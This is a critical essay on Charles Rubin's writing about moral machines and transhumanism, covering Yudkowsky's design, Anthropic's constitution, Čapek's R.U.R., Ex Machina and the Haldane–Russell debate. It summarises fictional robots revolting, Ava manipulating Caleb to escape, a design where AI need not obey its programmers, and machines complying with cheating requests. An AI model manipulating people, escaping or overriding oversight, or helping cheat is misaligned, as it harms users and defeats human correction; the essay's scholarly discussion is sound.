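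Yudkowsky also considered appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the future the AI had planned and answer only yes or no. But he realised that a judge might reject moral progress. He wrote that if Americans in 1800 had seen the year 2000, even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. He did not solve this dilemma, which Rubin also described seven years later.

However, people can correct a machine without being wiser than it. A passenger who pulls the emergency brake need not be a better driver than the one at the controls. Rubin's dilemma is serious only if the machine has the final say, which designers can refuse to give it. But this defence does not fully apply to Yudkowsky's 2001 design, in which a mature AI would obey its programmers no more than anyone else.

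Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026 and used in training, is more cautious. It mostly explains why Claude should act as it describes, but it sets firm rules for some high-stakes cases. During the current phase of AI development, Claude should generally give priority to not undermining appropriate human oversight when its aims conflict, because its values may be flawed. Rubin did not consider that a developer could try to teach a machine morals while assuming that the training may have failed. The document cannot show that the training works, and because one company wrote it, Rubin can still ask what qualifies that company to teach morals.

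### Five good robots

Rubin thinks designers could learn more from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which opened in Prague in 1921 and introduced the word "robot". In the play, an island factory called Rossum's Universal Robots sells huge numbers of artificial workers. They are made of living matter and look human, but lack whatever a labourer supposedly doesn't need. The robots eventually kill every human except one.

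Yudkowsky found robot rebellions of this kind silly. He argued that humans resent their masters because resentment was useful in their ancestors' tribal politics, and that it would not simply appear in a machine. But Rubin is more interested in the humans who make the robots. He finds five different ideas of a good robot in the play, and argues that several apparently kind motives help bring about the disaster.

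The engineers think a good robot is a worker that obeys without reward or complaint. They make the robots unable to feel pain, perhaps because this lets them work longer, and as a result the robots carelessly damage their bodies. Occasionally a robot stops working and gnashes its teeth. Harry Domin, the factory's director, considers this a production flaw, but Rubin suspects that overwork causes it.

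Domin wants robots to free everyone from labour, so that people "will live only to perfect themselves". He accepts that "some awful things may happen" on the way. Busman, the bookkeeper, thinks a good robot is one that sells, and he blames public demand for whatever follows. Helena Glory, who marries Domin, wants robots and humans to treat each other as equals. She persuades the head of research to make several hundred robots more human because she hopes they will hate people less, and one of them starts the revolt.

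Alquist, a builder and the last man alive, finds two robots who love each other. He tests them by threatening to dissect one, and each begs to die in the other's place. He calls them the new Adam and Eve and is ready to die in the hope that life will go on. Rubin warns that Čapek may not have shared this hope.

A play is weak evidence about real machines. Rubin suggests that today's designs may go wrong as the robots in Čapek's play do, but they would have to resemble humans more than Yudkowsky's designs do. Rubin's point about the makers is sounder. An idealist and a salesman may both want a "friendly" machine but mean quite different things by the word, and each can find reasons not to feel responsible for the result.

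### When the machine works

In the play, women have stopped having children before the revolt succeeds. Alquist blames a life in which nobody has to work or suffer. Rubin bases an argument on this that does not depend on anything going wrong with the robots. He asks whether any good can come of making robots more responsible "so that we can be less responsible".

Rubin says that a moral machine is a safe slave. Owning slaves is notoriously bad for the masters' character, and he thinks it may be worse when they are masters only in name. The better the machines work, the more we will rely on them, and the more they will in fact govern us. We already depend on cars and power stations, but they do not decide where we should go or what we should use electricity for. Each task we hand over also makes it easier to imagine handing over the next, until it is hard to see what people are for. Rubin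 admits that this "may not even be most likely to end this badly".

The comparison with slavery is limited because slavery corrupts masters largely by teaching them to ignore other people's suffering, and a machine that feels nothing does not suffer. Giving up one duty can also leave more time for another, as when a machine does the accounts and a parent spends the evening with the children. Rubin would have to show that people tend to give up the duties that matter. Keiper and Schulman describe two popular visions of life among clever machines, in which people either become artists and thinkers or sink into idle consumption, as in the film *WALL-E*. They regard both as distortions of human nature.

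In 2025 Nils Köbis and colleagues published experiments in Nature testing whether people cheat more when a machine does the cheating for them. Participants reported the results of die rolls and earned more for higher numbers. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, compared with about three quarters when they gave a machine explicit rules for what to report. Fewer than 16% were honest when they only had to choose a goal for the machine, somewhere between accuracy and profit.

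These results support Rubin's suspicion that delegation can loosen people's sense of responsibility. But much depends on how people delegate, since most participants stayed honest when they had to spell out what the machine should do. In other experiments, participants gave instructions in ordinary language and did not consistently request more cheating from machines than from human helpers. The machines, though, complied with requests for outright cheating far more often than the humans did. A moral machine would presumably have refused, so the experiments do not test Rubin's claim about machines that work as they should. They also do not show whether delegation changes people's character over the years.

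### Robots that look human

Keiper and Schulman argued that a being without longings very like ours "cannot be our friend". Rubin later wrote about robots that seem to have such longings. *Mind Games* (Rubin, 2017) discusses the film *Ex Machina*, in which Nathan, a technology magnate, asks Caleb, a young programmer, to judge whether a robot named Ava is conscious. Nathan has based her looks on Caleb's searches for pornography. He later says the real test was whether she could manipulate Caleb into helping her escape. She succeeds, and leaves Caleb locked in the building, probably to starve.

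Rubin points out that Ava would have been no less human if she had been grateful to Caleb. Nathan is selfish and dislikes people, and he built a machine that displays the human traits he considered important. Few developers share Nathan's motives, but Rubin expects ordinary ones, such as profit and efficiency, to shape robots in the same way. This seems right whether or not robots can be conscious. A company that earns money for every hour a customer spends with a robot has a reason to make the robot hard to leave.

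Rubin worries most about people who turn to robots for care or love. A robot may eventually disappoint them by proving to lack something human, or it may never disappoint them because they have come to expect so little that they no longer want anything richer from other people. In *Robotic Souls*, Rubin calls this a "double failure". He asks whether we should have been happy for Caleb if he had ended up with Ava, or sad that he had never grown up enough to find happiness with a real woman.

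Rubin's argument proves too much when applied to robot companions in general, because he counts both satisfaction and dissatisfaction against them. It is more convincing about someone like Caleb, who is young and could still find a human partner. An elderly person who has outlived their friends may not have that option, and a robot that is merely good enough could still be better than being alone.

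## Progress and the history of the wish to surpass humanity

Rubin keeps asking whether posthumans and moral machines would make life better, so he needs a way to tell progress from mere change. He took up that problem in *Daedalus and Icarus Revisited* (The New Atlantis, 2005), which begins with two meanings of moral progress. The physicist Freeman Dyson warned that science would bring misery unless ethics progressed too, which suggests that new powers call for new ideals. Abraham Lincoln saw the principles of the Declaration of Independence as a fixed standard that a free society keeps approaching but never perfectly reaches. Rubin sees difficulties in both ideas but clearly sympathizes more with Lincoln.

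### Haldane and Russell

The essay examines an exchange between two British intellectuals, the biochemist J. B. S. Haldane and the philosopher Bertrand Russell. Haldane gave a lecture to the Heretics, a Cambridge discussion club, in February 1923, and Russell published a reply the next year.

In *Daedalus, or, Science and the Future*, Haldane (1923) argued that every biological invention begins as a "perversion" and ends as a ritual. Drinking a cow's milk would disgust anyone who had never heard of it, but we find it natural. To show how far such acceptance could go, he invented an essay by "a rather stupid undergraduate" living 150 years later. The student calmly reports that an engineered alga has turned the sea purple and that most British babies now develop outside the womb. Haldane hoped that family life would survive, but attributed this hope to his Victorian sympathies.

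He concluded that "no beliefs, no values, no institutions are safe", and that the future was hopeful only if people could adjust their morality to their powers. He expected fear to make them do it. Idealists had called for an end to war for centuries, but he thought chemists and aircraft designers had brought about the League of Nations by making war intolerable.

In *Icarus, or The Future of Science*, Russell (1924) worried less about the inventions than about the people who would control them. He observed that dogs overeat because their wolf ancestors needed a fierce appetite, and that humans have similarly inherited a taste for power and rivalry, which science lets them indulge. He compared big businesses to football teams, which would rather beat each other than score far more goals by taking turns to kick the ball into each net.

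Russell thought that physiologists would eventually learn to control emotions, and he imagined a secret society of physiologists kidnapping the world's rulers and injecting them with benevolence. But he thought physiologists would do this only if they were benevolent themselves. Otherwise they would prefer to earn titles and fortunes by making army recruits more ferocious. Russell's one solid hope was that a single power, perhaps the United States, would dominate the world and gradually become an orderly world government, but he wondered whether the collapse of civilization might be preferable.

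Rubin concludes that "Russell disarms virtue, Haldane relativizes it." He argues that if morality must keep adapting to whatever scientists make possible, might makes right, and that if virtue is as feeble as Russell thought, it cannot guide anything. Neither man asks what a good human life is, so progress comes to mean little more than accumulating knowledge and hoping for the best. Rubin thinks this helps explain why many people see any ethical limit on research as a threat to progress.

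Rubin's reading of Haldane is only half right. Haldane did write that we must learn "not to take traditional morals too seriously". But when Rubin quotes Haldane's claim that greater power can make good actions bad, he omits Haldane's reason, that virtues are means between two extremes and therefore "essentially quantitative". This is Aristotle's view, not relativism. Courage, for example, lies between cowardice and rashness, and how much risk is courageous depends on what is at stake.

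Haldane's examples fit this view. Resignation to an epidemic is no longer a virtue once people know how to stop it, and patriotism can destroy the world once they have modern weapons. In both cases human life matters as much as before, and only the way to protect it has changed. The second example also reverses "might makes right", because greater power made patriotism worse. Haldane's real fault was relying on familiar standards such as peace and justice while announcing that no values were safe.

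Rubin names Julian Huxley as one of the great critics of technological progress whom Haldane influenced, but he presumably means Julian's brother Aldous, who wrote *Brave New World*. The mistake matters for the later history because Julian popularised the word "transhumanism".

Russell also had a standard, though a vague one. He called rulers' purposes evil when they reduced the things people agree are good. Rubin suspects that Russell ignored the effect of science on people's outlook because he believed people would follow instinct whatever they thought. Russell himself said that the subject was too large for a short book and had so far mattered less.

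Rubin has a better answer to Russell's pessimism, based on an example from Russell's own book. Some early Quaker shopkeepers refused to haggle because they thought it a lie to ask more than they would accept, and customers liked this so much that the shopkeepers grew rich. If a moral principle can restrain greed, rivalry need not always outweigh kindness. The story of the physiologists is also less of a problem than Russell supposed, since people who are only moderately kind might still want to become kinder.

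Rubin ends the essay by calling for a serious investigation of what it means to live well. He doesn't carry it out there, so his complaint against Haldane and Russell also applies to him. He tried to do more in his book *Eclipse of Man*.

### From Condorcet to thinking machines

In a passage from the book's introduction published in The New Atlantis, Rubin recalls Francis Bacon's phrase "the relief of man's estate", which means using science to reduce human hardship. He says this project has had "marvelous success" in giving people longer, healthier and wealthier lives, and asks how a project to help people gave rise to a wish to replace them. He later summarized his answer in The New Atlantis, writing that transhumanism emerged from a crisis in Enlightenment ideas of material progress that began with the theories of Thomas Malthus and Charles Darwin.

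The Marquis de Condorcet represents the idea of progress before the crisis. He wrote *Outlines of an Historical View of the Progress of the Human Mind* while hiding from the Jacobins, and it appeared in 1795, a year after his death. In it, he wrote that people could forecast their own future much as they predict natural events. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *On Condorcet's "Sketch"*, he was convinced that growing knowledge would bring freedom, affluence and moral compassion. He expected human beings themselves to enjoy these benefits.

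Malthus answered him in 1798. He calculated that if a population doubled every 25 years while its food supply grew by a fixed amount over the same period, then after 225 years there would be 512 times as many people and only ten times as much food. Progress might therefore end in hunger. Darwin applied the same reasoning to all living things. More are born than can survive, those better suited to their surroundings leave more offspring, and species change as a result. Humanity began to look like a passing stage in a long competition. People who still believed in progress could look for resources beyond the Earth, or for something better than humans.

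In *The Martyrdom of Man* (1872), quoted in First Things' *Early Transhumanism*, the British writer Winwood Reade held that our minds have outgrown bodies that "belong to the lower animals". He thought science would transform those bodies by means we could not understand even if someone explained them to us. He asked the "pure and radiant beings" of the future to remember that they would owe their happiness to us. In this view, progress still gives human suffering a purpose, but the benefit goes to those future beings.

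Nikolai Fedorov, a Russian librarian, wanted humanity to bring all its dead ancestors back to life. This would make Malthus's problem of overpopulation much worse, so he also wanted humanity to settle other worlds. The French astronomer Camille Flammarion popularised the idea that other worlds are inhabited, and he wrote a novel that follows humanity to its end on a dying Earth. After him, it was easier to imagine intelligent life continuing without us.

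Haldane approached the problem through biology. His story *The Last Judgment*, which Rubin discusses in the 2005 essay, takes place forty million years from now. People have drawn so much power from the tides that the Moon's orbit shrinks, and the Moon eventually breaks up and destroys all life on Earth. Most people are too contented to change, but a small group engineers a new kind of human, restless and unhappy enough to survive on Venus. Rubin points out that if happiness means stagnation, as it does in this story, it cannot be a measure of progress.

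The physicist J. D. Bernal published *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* in the same series as Haldane and Russell. McCray (2015) reports in *Worldly Devils* that Bernal expected a conflict between "the humanizers and the mechanizers" and took the mechanizers' side. Bernal wrote in his book that as religion gives way to science, hopes shift from the soul to the species. He also imagined humanity dividing in two, with part-mechanical rulers looking after people who remained human, contented and ignorant.

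Rubin then turns to the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, whose researchers assume that any civilization we hear from will probably be more advanced than ours. Listening for radio signals doesn't require altering humanity, but Law & Liberty's *Rebooting Human Nature* suggests the two are connected because people first imagined meeting superior beings and then aspired to become them.

In Arthur C. Clarke's novel *Childhood's End* (1953), aliens first bring peace and comfort to the Earth, then watch over human children who merge into a single disembodied mind and destroy the planet in the process. Catholic World Report's *To Be, Or Not To Be (Human)* notes that C. S. Lewis admired the book because Clarke at least saw that people want something greater than a comfortable life.

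In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Eric Drexler described nanotechnology, machines small enough to build things molecule by molecule. Enthusiasts hoped it would end disease and let people redesign their bodies. But Malthus's problem rem ​ains. In his review of Rubin's book for the Claremont Review of Books, Mark Blitz lists among the worries that a growing population might be unable "to spread rapidly enough to obtain the resources we need". The last thinkers in the sequence, Moravec and Kurzweil, would turn the mind into software. In Moravec's version, machines win Darwin's competition and people survive, if at all, by joining them.

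### What the history can show

Comfort found this selection haphazard. In his review for Issues in Science and Technology, he accused Rubin of cherry-picking a handful of books, some of them minor by Rubin's own admission, and of spending "a good third" of his own book on plot summaries. Rubin replied that plot summary takes up 9 of 215 pages, or about 4%, and that Comfort had mistaken close analysis for summary. The page count does not explain why he chose these books. He also complained, fairly, that Comfort never mentioned the argument about Malthus and Darwin, but he exaggerates when he says the review omits his arguments altogether.

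The choice matters because thinkers can have similar ideas without having influenced one another. Some of the links are solid. Haldane influenced Olaf Stapledon's *Last and First Men*, a novel about eighteen successive human species. Cosma Shalizi's *In the Future* cites the novelist John Brunner's view that Haldane, Russell and Bernal inspired two generations of science-fiction writers. But Law & Liberty suggests that transhumanists may think their ideas are new because they don't know their predecessors. If so, Reade and Fedorov are unlikely to have influenced them directly. The New Atlantis more cautiously describes Rubin's book as a study of "intellectual precursors".

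Even an accurate history of transhumanism's origins would not show that it is wrong. Astronomy and astrology have common origins, and vaccination comes from Bacon's project as much as mind uploading does. Jerry Salyer, the reviewer for Catholic World Report, thinks Rubin should have stressed more how close transhumanism is to ordinary American liberalism. He points out that mainstream politicians also praise "creative destruction", Rubin's phrase for what transhumanists want. If Salyer is right, condemning transhumanism for its origins would also mean condemning much that Rubin accepts.

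The history is more useful for showing that the promise has changed from a better life for human beings, in Condorcet, to a better life for their successors, in Reade. Rubin argues that transhumanists still win support with Condorcet's promise, although their own assumptions lead to Reade's. In a passage that Blitz quotes, Rubin objects that "people like us are not going to be around" for the better world transhumanists promise. Readers could judge this argument without knowing about Reade, but the comparison makes the change easier to see.

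We can also use the history to identify the problems that replacing humanity was supposed to solve, and ask whether we still have them. Since Malthus wrote, the world's population has grown more than eightfold and its food supply has grown faster still. In many countries people now have too few children to replace themselves. Scarcity may return, but it is no longer much of a reason to give up on human bodies. Darwin's problem is harder to dismiss, because machines that outperform people would be new competitors.

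Palmer (2016), in a review of *Eclipse of Man*, objected that what Rubin calls extinction may be evolution. A species can indeed disappear by evolving into another, which is very different from dying out without descendants. But calling the change evolution doesn't make it an improvement, since evolution also produces parasites such as tapeworms. Rubin still needs a standard for deciding which changes are good.

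### Ordinary life as a standard

Rubin's last chapter discusses three versions of the story of Icarus, who flew too near the sun on wings his father Daedalus had made. In Pieter Bruegel's *Landscape with the Fall of Icarus*, a farmer ploughs, a shepherd minds his flock and a ship sails by, while only the drowning boy's legs are visible in the corner. Rubin observes that thousands of years before Bruegel, people grew food, tended animals, traded goods and had "disobedient children". He thinks these continuities let us judge whether a change is progress.

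The painting could also support a less comforting reading, since nobody in it helps the boy. Ordinary life has always included much that we are glad to lose. Burying children was once as common a part of it as ploughing, and Haldane remarked that no British slum in his day had even a third of the infant death rate of the medieval royal family.

But this example shows how Rubin's standard could work. Medieval parents loved their children, so they would have recognised the fall in infant deaths as an improvement without needing new values. Haldane's undergraduate, by contrast, approves of his world mainly because he grew up in it. Rubin can therefore accept enormous changes, provided they serve attachments that people already have. He has more trouble with improvements that people learn to value only afterwards, and the history of moral reform contains many of those.

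Neal Stephenson's novel *The Diamond Age* (1995) helps Rubin's case because its characters have extraordinary technology but familiar troubles. In a world transformed by nanotechnology, an engineer named Hackworth designs an interactive book to educate a lord's granddaughter. HILOBROW's *Diamond Age 75 (37)* (2019) explains that Hackworth makes an illegal copy for his own daughter, which ends up with Nell, a four-year-old from the slums. Nanotechnology has not abolished slums or a father's ambition for his child. Nell also needs a person as well as a clever machine, and the actress who voices her book comes to care for her almost as a mother would. Still, the book saves Nell, so the story also makes ambitious technology look good.

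Rubin therefore recommends modesty. He thinks people should keep improving human life, but slowly enough to learn what each change does, and without making the end of humanity their goal. He argues that "limited and flawed creators" will probably pass their flaws on to what they make. This is close to Russell's worry about the physiologists, but Rubin does not share Russell's despair. He also wants people to keep trying new things. In a later essay on space exploration for The New Atlantis, he argued that we would never do so if we had to solve the human condition first.

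Comfort thinks modesty is useless as a guide. "Scale back to where?" he asks, and wonders whether a federal modesty commission would draw the line. He recommends humility instead, because every advance in science reveals how much we had failed to understand. In 1910, for example, Mendel's genetics seemed to explain heredity completely, and governments used it to justify sterilizing people. Comfort thinks anyone who tried to direct human evolution today would almost surely "muck it up".

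Rubin answers that one could mock a federal humility commission just as easily. He chose the word "modesty" to stress that we cannot avoid moral choices, and he points out that we are gaining new powers even if we overestimate them. Rubin's argument is better in the long run because Comfort's objection to redesigning people gets weaker as biologists learn more, while Rubin's would remain even if they knew exactly what they were doing.

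But Comfort is right that people can be modest and still not know where to stop. Law & Liberty cites the book's example of tiny devices in the eye, which could treat disease or sharpen a sniper's sight. A modest doctor and a modest general could each approve the device without trying to surpass humanity. Rubin thinks such choices could supply building blocks for a posthuman future even when people make them for ordinary reasons.

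Blitz doubts that the standard of goodness is in as much danger as Rubin fears. In the Claremont Review of Books, he argues that truth, beauty and virtue cannot change, although our successors might appreciate them differently. He also argues that some conflicts would remain, because houses on beautiful beaches would still be scarce and honesty will always differ from lying.

One of Rubin's colleagues replied in The New Atlantis that posthumans might lose the ability to guide themselves by truth and virtue, even if these remained good. Honesty, for instance, would hardly matter to a single merged mind, because it would have nobody to deceive. This is possible, but it doesn't show that less extreme posthumans would lose that ability. Blitz's view also helps Rubin, because if goodness does not change, people can criticise a posthuman world by standards that its inhabitants ought to accept.

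The reviewer for Law & Liberty, whom Rubin thanks in the book's acknowledgements, asks whether modesty could ever win over people who want a grand vision. Rubin compares transhumanism to Marxism, which offered its followers a perfect future and a leading part in bringing it about. The West offered nothing as exciting, and he calls the defeat of Marxism "an incompletely accomplished task". The reviewer concludes that people will always have to resist such visions.

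An exciting vision is no more likely to be true than a dull one, but Rubin cannot ignore a vision's appeal, because he takes transhumanism seriously partly for its power to attract followers. He does have a better record to cite than transhumanists do. Nobody has yet moved a human mind into a machine, while piecemeal improvements such as clean water and vaccines have more than doubled human life expectancy since Condorcet's time.
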